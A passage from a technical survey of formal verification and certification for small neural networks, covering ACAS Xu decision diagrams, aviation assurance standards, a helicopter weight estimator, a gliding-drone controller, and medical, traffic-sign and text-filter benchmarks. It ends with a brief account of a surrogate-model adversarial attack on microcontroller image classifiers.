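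To apply this to ACAS Xu, they number the grid values of each input in binary, using 30 bits in total for the six inputs other than the previous advisory. Neighbouring values differ by a single bit in their code, which lets more of the diagram be shared because neighbouring situations usually have the same advisory. Automatically changing the order in which the diagram tests the bits also cut the diagram for the table that applies after a strong right turn from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

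There is one diagram for each previous advisory. The memory needed for one of them compares as follows:

| Representation | Memory | Agrees with the table |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 MB | yes |
| Nine neural networks | 0.5 MB | not always |
| Networks with stored corrections | at least 65 MB | yes |
| Decision diagram | 1.8–2.8 MB | yes |

The size given for the table includes the scores of all the advisories, which the diagrams leave out. Boniol and colleagues estimate that a table with only the final advisories would need about 94 MB, still more than 30 times as much as a diagram. The size given for the stored corrections comes from earlier work on a restricted version of the problem, and the results of Christensen and colleagues suggest that a better-chosen network could reduce it.

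The five diagrams together take about 12 MB, which is small for an avionics computer but about six times the flash memory of the Cortex-M7. The 45 networks take 2.4 MB as 32-bit floats. They would fit on the M7 if quantized to 8 bits, but the existing proofs would not cover the quantized networks.

Boniol and colleagues timed both versions on four embedded boards with 10 million random situations. The original tables were too large to load on any of them. Times are in microseconds:

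| Board | Network, average | Diagram, average | Network, longest | Diagram, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeagleBone Green | 514 | 7.4 | 16,358 | 5,786 |
| BeagleBone X15 | 72 | 2.9 | 5,267 | 1,064 |
| StarFive JH7110 (RISC-V) | 279 | 5.4 | 4,574 | 404 |
| Kria KR260 | 199 | 3.1 | 1,400 | 188 |

On average, the diagrams were 25 to 70 times faster than the networks. This is plausible because a diagram needs at most a few dozen questions to produce an advisory, while a network needs 13,000 multiplications. The exact ratios are less certain because some of the measurements must be wrong. The shortest time recorded for a network on a desktop computer was 9 nanoseconds, which is far too short for that many multiplications. On two of the four boards, the longest times were hundreds of times the diagrams' averages, which a designer of a real-time system would have to explain. On an FPGA, the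 diagram always took between 1.2 and 2.2 microseconds but used more than 70% of the chip's block memory.

Diagrams are also easy to verify. The program builds a second diagram for the situations a property covers and a third for the advisories it allows, then checks whether any covered situation leads to a forbidden advisory. A property's conditions can relate inputs to each other. For instance, Boniol and colleagues proved that the tables give "clear of conflict" when an intruder is behind the aircraft at a distance of 8,500 to 62,000 feet, on nearly the same heading and no faster than the aircraft. The speed condition compares two inputs, so separate ranges for the two speeds can't express it.

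When Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties, the tables themselves violated properties 1, 2, 5 and 7. They conclude that it is unclear whether the tables or the properties should define correct behaviour. The conflict is smaller than it first appears. Katz and colleagues applied properties 5 and 7 only to networks for the previous advisory "clear of conflict", and the matching table satisfies both; the violations occur after other advisories. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, which the diagrams do not store, so those two results must depend on restating the properties in terms of the final advisory.

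The main drawback of the diagrams is that they don't keep the scores. Without them, the system can't combine the scores of several intruders or average over uncertain measurements. Boniol and colleagues limit their method to encounters with one intruder. The networks keep the scores, so for now the diagrams can replace only part of what the networks do.

### What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation software normally follows DO-178C, a standard under which developers trace every piece of code to a written requirement. This approach suits neural networks poorly because their behaviour comes from training data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper with objectives for machine learning, and the US Federal Aviation Administration has published initial guidance.

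According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA's paper asks developers for four main kinds of evidence:

- a bound on how much worse the model may perform on new data
- verification against a formal specification
- stable and robust behaviour throughout the conditions for which the system is designed
- the same stability in rare and extreme cases

They add that tests on a finite set of examples cannot meet these objectives on their own. A robustness certificate could supply part of the third and fourth kinds of evidence, but it covers only the neighbourhood of one input, and the objectives apply to the whole operating range.

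EASA's process is W-shaped. The first V covers the data, the training and the checking of the trained model, and the second covers the program on the target computer. As of August 2026, a joint group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE was still turning this process into a standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which builds on DO-178C for software and DO-254 for hardware. Regulators are expected to recognise the standard as a way to show compliance, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025).

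The evidence required also depends on what a failure could cause. DO-178C has five assurance levels, from A for catastrophic failures to E for harmless ones. Developers have shown that conventional processes can work for a few machine-learning systems up to level C, such as one that reads runway signs. Christensen and colleagues consider these processes insufficient above that level. A wrong collision-avoidance advisory could be catastrophic, so collision-avoidance networks, which have the most proofs, must still meet some of the strictest requirements.

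A helicopter weight estimator from Airbus shows what the requirements look like in practice. Helicopters have no sensor for their total weight in flight, so crews work with a cautious estimate. Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, use a recurrent network that reads 14 flight measurements at 25 points in time during take-off. They assume level C and set these requirements, among others:

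- The average error is below 3% of the maximum take-off weight, or 150 kg for a five-tonne helicopter.
- With a probability of at least 99%, the error over all possible data is within 5% of the error measured in tests.
- If every input rises by the smallest step that the number format can represent, the output changes by less than 0.001.
- No input within the permitted ranges makes an intermediate value exceed its specified range.
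- The program on the aircraft gives exactly the same output, bit for bit, as the trained model.
- One prediction takes less than a millisecond.

Valot and colleagues call the third requirement "stability" and the fourth "robustness", but most papers on certification use these words differently. The third resembles a robustness property with a tiny radius, except that it shifts all inputs by the same amount in the same direction, while an ℓ∞ certificate lets each input change separately. It is stricter in one way, because it applies to every permitted combination of inputs and not just to test examples.

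The fourth requirement affected the design. Values in a recurrent network with ReLUs can keep growing from one time step to the next, so Valot and colleagues replaced these functions with ones that clip the result to a fixed range. This also removed the slow exponentials. They ran the network on two older avionics computers and consider it suitable for functions such as on-board alerts. Their verification relies on exact replication and statistical tests, so the estimator illustrates the aviation process more than formal certification.

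### Remaining life of aircraft parts

Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, contributed a benchmark with three convolutional networks that use measurements from several sensors over time to estimate how long a mechanical part will last. Airlines could use such estimates to service parts when needed instead of at fixed intervals, and pilots could see the condition of a part during flight. The networks would take up 60 to 262 KB at 8 bits per parameter, which fits in the Cortex-M4's flash.

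The benchmark has three kinds of property. For robustness, between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%, and the estimate must stay close to its original value. For monotonicity, inputs shift by 5% to 20% in one direction from a recorded point, and the estimate must move in the correct direction; for example, a part's predicted life should not increase if it shows more wear. The third kind requires the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges.

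Monotonicity is useful here because an engineer can state it without knowing the correct answer. Nobody can say exactly how long a worn bearing will last, but a network that predicts a longer life as wear increases is clearly wrong. But a network that always gives the same estimate, like the always-frog classifier, would pass both of these checks, so the third kind of property and ordinary accuracy tests are still necessary.

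Collins proposed the benchmark to give verification researchers a realistic aviation problem. Collins also wrote a report with EASA in 2023 on formal methods for machine learning. The networks are test cases, and Ladner and colleagues do not describe them as part of a product.

### A drone with a 77-parameter controller

*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) studies drones a few centimetres wide that glide like the winged seeds of the Javan cucumber. Swarms of them could measure weather or pollution. Weight is the main hardware limit, so one idea is to print the network as an analogue circuit on the drone's flexible body.

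The controller reads the drone's position, angle and velocities every half second and shifts the drone's centre of mass to keep it on a straight descending path. It has 11 ReLUs and 77 parameters, calculated from its layer sizes. Kessler and colleagues trained one version ordinarily and another with adversarial training, and checked both in two ways.

The first check covers the network alone, for all inputs within the range of the training data. One property requires the controller to pitch the drone down whenever it is more than a distance y* above the path. A smaller y* gives a stronger guarantee, and the smallest that could be proved was 46 for ordinary training, 30 for adversarial training and 27 for a method that trains on the property itself. The horizontal positions in the data only range from about 0.5 to 42, so even the best guarantee applies only when the drone is far off course.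 The matching property for a drone below the path held only from 42 upwards, for every training method. Kessler and colleagues call these regions too wide to be useful.

They also checked local robustness around the training points. With a radius of 0.001 on normalised inputs and an allowed output change of 0.01, the verifier proved robustness at 17.0% of the points for the ordinary network and 23.9% for the adversarially trained one.

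The second check includes the physics. Starting from a small range of heights, with all other values fixed, CORA computed every position the drone could reach in 20 seconds. With the adversarially trained controller, the drone provably ended within a distance of 2 from the path, but the proof failed for the ordinary controller. Some of these calculations took more than eight hours, even after Kessler and colleagues simplified the equations and divided the starting range into parts. Wider starting ranges in several variables made the computed region grow until the program crashed.

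This difficulty most likely comes from the equations of flight, which contain many non-linear terms whose approximation errors accumulate over time. The network has only 11 ReLUs, which allow at most 2,048 on/off patterns, so making the controller smaller would not have helped. The study uses a two-dimensional simulation without turbulence, and a proof for a real drone would be harder.

### Seizures and irregular heartbeats

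Baninajjar and colleagues tested their sparse networks on two medical tasks where a missed event can be fatal. For epileptic seizures, they trained a separate network for each of 23 patients, using brain signals from two pairs of electrodes. For irregular heartbeats, they trained one for each of 14 patients. If the filters move one value at a time, a heartbeat network has about 31,000 parameters, few enough to fit in a cheap microcontroller. However, they ran the experiments on a laptop with public recordings and specified no hardware limit.

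The property is robustness to small changes in every signal value, up to 0.01 for seizures and 0.2 for heartbeats. Linear programming made the networks sparser and so easier to verify, as described earlier:

| Task | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, sparse | Largest gain in proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures | 85.7% | 82.5% | 24 times as many |
| Heartbeats | 91.5% | 92.0% | 34 times as many |

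The large gains come at radii where very little could be proved about the original networks. The accuracy figures matter more for patients. A sparse seizure network misclassifies more than one in six recordings even without any disturbance, and a certificate can't correct those errors. The seizure data average only about 250 samples per patient, and a fifth of those are for testing, so each patient's result is based on about 50 samples. Each patient's network also needs its own proofs.

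A medical device would probably also need separate figures for missed events and false alarms, because certified accuracy combines the two even though missing a seizure is much worse than a false alarm.

### Binarized traffic-sign classifiers

Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara contributed three binarized networks that recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign. One-bit weights are attractive here because cars have limited computing power and energy for such tasks.

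| Image size | Binary weights | Real-valued parameters | Approximate memory | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1,772,896 | 2,368 | 231 KB | 96.5% |
| 48 × 48 | 904,288 | 832 | 116 KB | 95.3% |
| 30 × 30 | 1,005,584 | 0 | 126 KB | 81.5% |

All three networks would fit in the flash of the Cortex-M4. The first two use batch normalisation, which accounts for their few real-valued parameters. The fully binary network is much less accurate, but it also receives smaller images, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by removing the last real-valued parameters.

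The benchmark tests ℓ∞ robustness at radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 on three images per network, for a total of 45 problems with a limit of 480 seconds each. These are enough problems to compare verifiers but far too few to estimate certified accuracy. Small pixel changes are also only one of the risks on a road. The largest network's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 81.5% on Chinese signs of the same kinds, and a robustness certificate for a German test image does not cover that kind of change.

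### Text filters with 128 hidden units

The safeNLP benchmark has two tiny networks that classify sentences. One recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, which matters because European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. The other recognises medical questions, which a chatbot might answer with harmful advice. Each network has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and could screen messages before they reach a larger system.

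A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the filter receives 30 values instead of the text. The benchmark includes variants of each sentence, made by changing letters and words and by having another language model rephrase it. The verifier must prove that the filter gives the right class everywhere in the smallest box that contains the values for all the variants. This is a robustness property whose region is based on meaning instead of a fixed radius.

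The best verifiers settle all of these problems, but the proofs about the filter have limits. A paraphrase that the creators did not think of may lie outside the box, and the box may contain points that don't correspond to any sentence. The proof also does not cover Sentence-BERT, a part of the system that is far larger than the filter and would not fit on a microcontroller.

### Keyword spotting, anomalies and intrusions

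Certificates are much less established for some of the most common tasks on small devices. A keyword spotter, for example, listens continuously for a phrase such as "OK Google", often on a device with less than 2 MB of flash. *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (Garai and Samui, 2025) reviews almost 250 papers and sorts the methods into seven groups, including model architecture, compression and automated design, none of which is formal verification. Someone may have certified a keyword spotter, but the review suggests that people who build them rarely try.

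Many anomaly detectors for sensors learn what normal data look like without labelled examples of faults, and Valot and colleagues note that such unsupervised learning is currently outside the scope of ED-324. Their helicopter system uses such a detector to recognise unusual inputs, but they leave it out of their requirements. An engineer would also have to decide what to prove. Robustness near normal readings limits false alarms, but guaranteeing that the detector catches real faults requires defining a fault.

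*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest formal benchmark to intrusion detection, a test for malware classifiers, which examine files instead of network traffic. An attacker may append harmless bytes or change parts of a file that never run, and the verifier must prove that the classification stays the same for every permitted change to the file's features. A similar test might work for network traffic if experts can specify which changes leave an attack functional.

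Attack tests alone can make a small network look safer than it is. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, attacked 8-bit image classifiers from a standard benchmark for microcontrollers. Existing attacks that use only the predicted class often succeed, but they need thousands of queries per image. The best existing attack that also uses the network's confidence scores lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 19.7 points at ε = 8/255. Huckelberry and colleagues instead trained a full-precision copy on the device's outputs for 50,000 images and attacked the copy, whose gradients are available. The resulting images lowered the device's accuracy by 47.3 points, from 85.3% to 38.0%.
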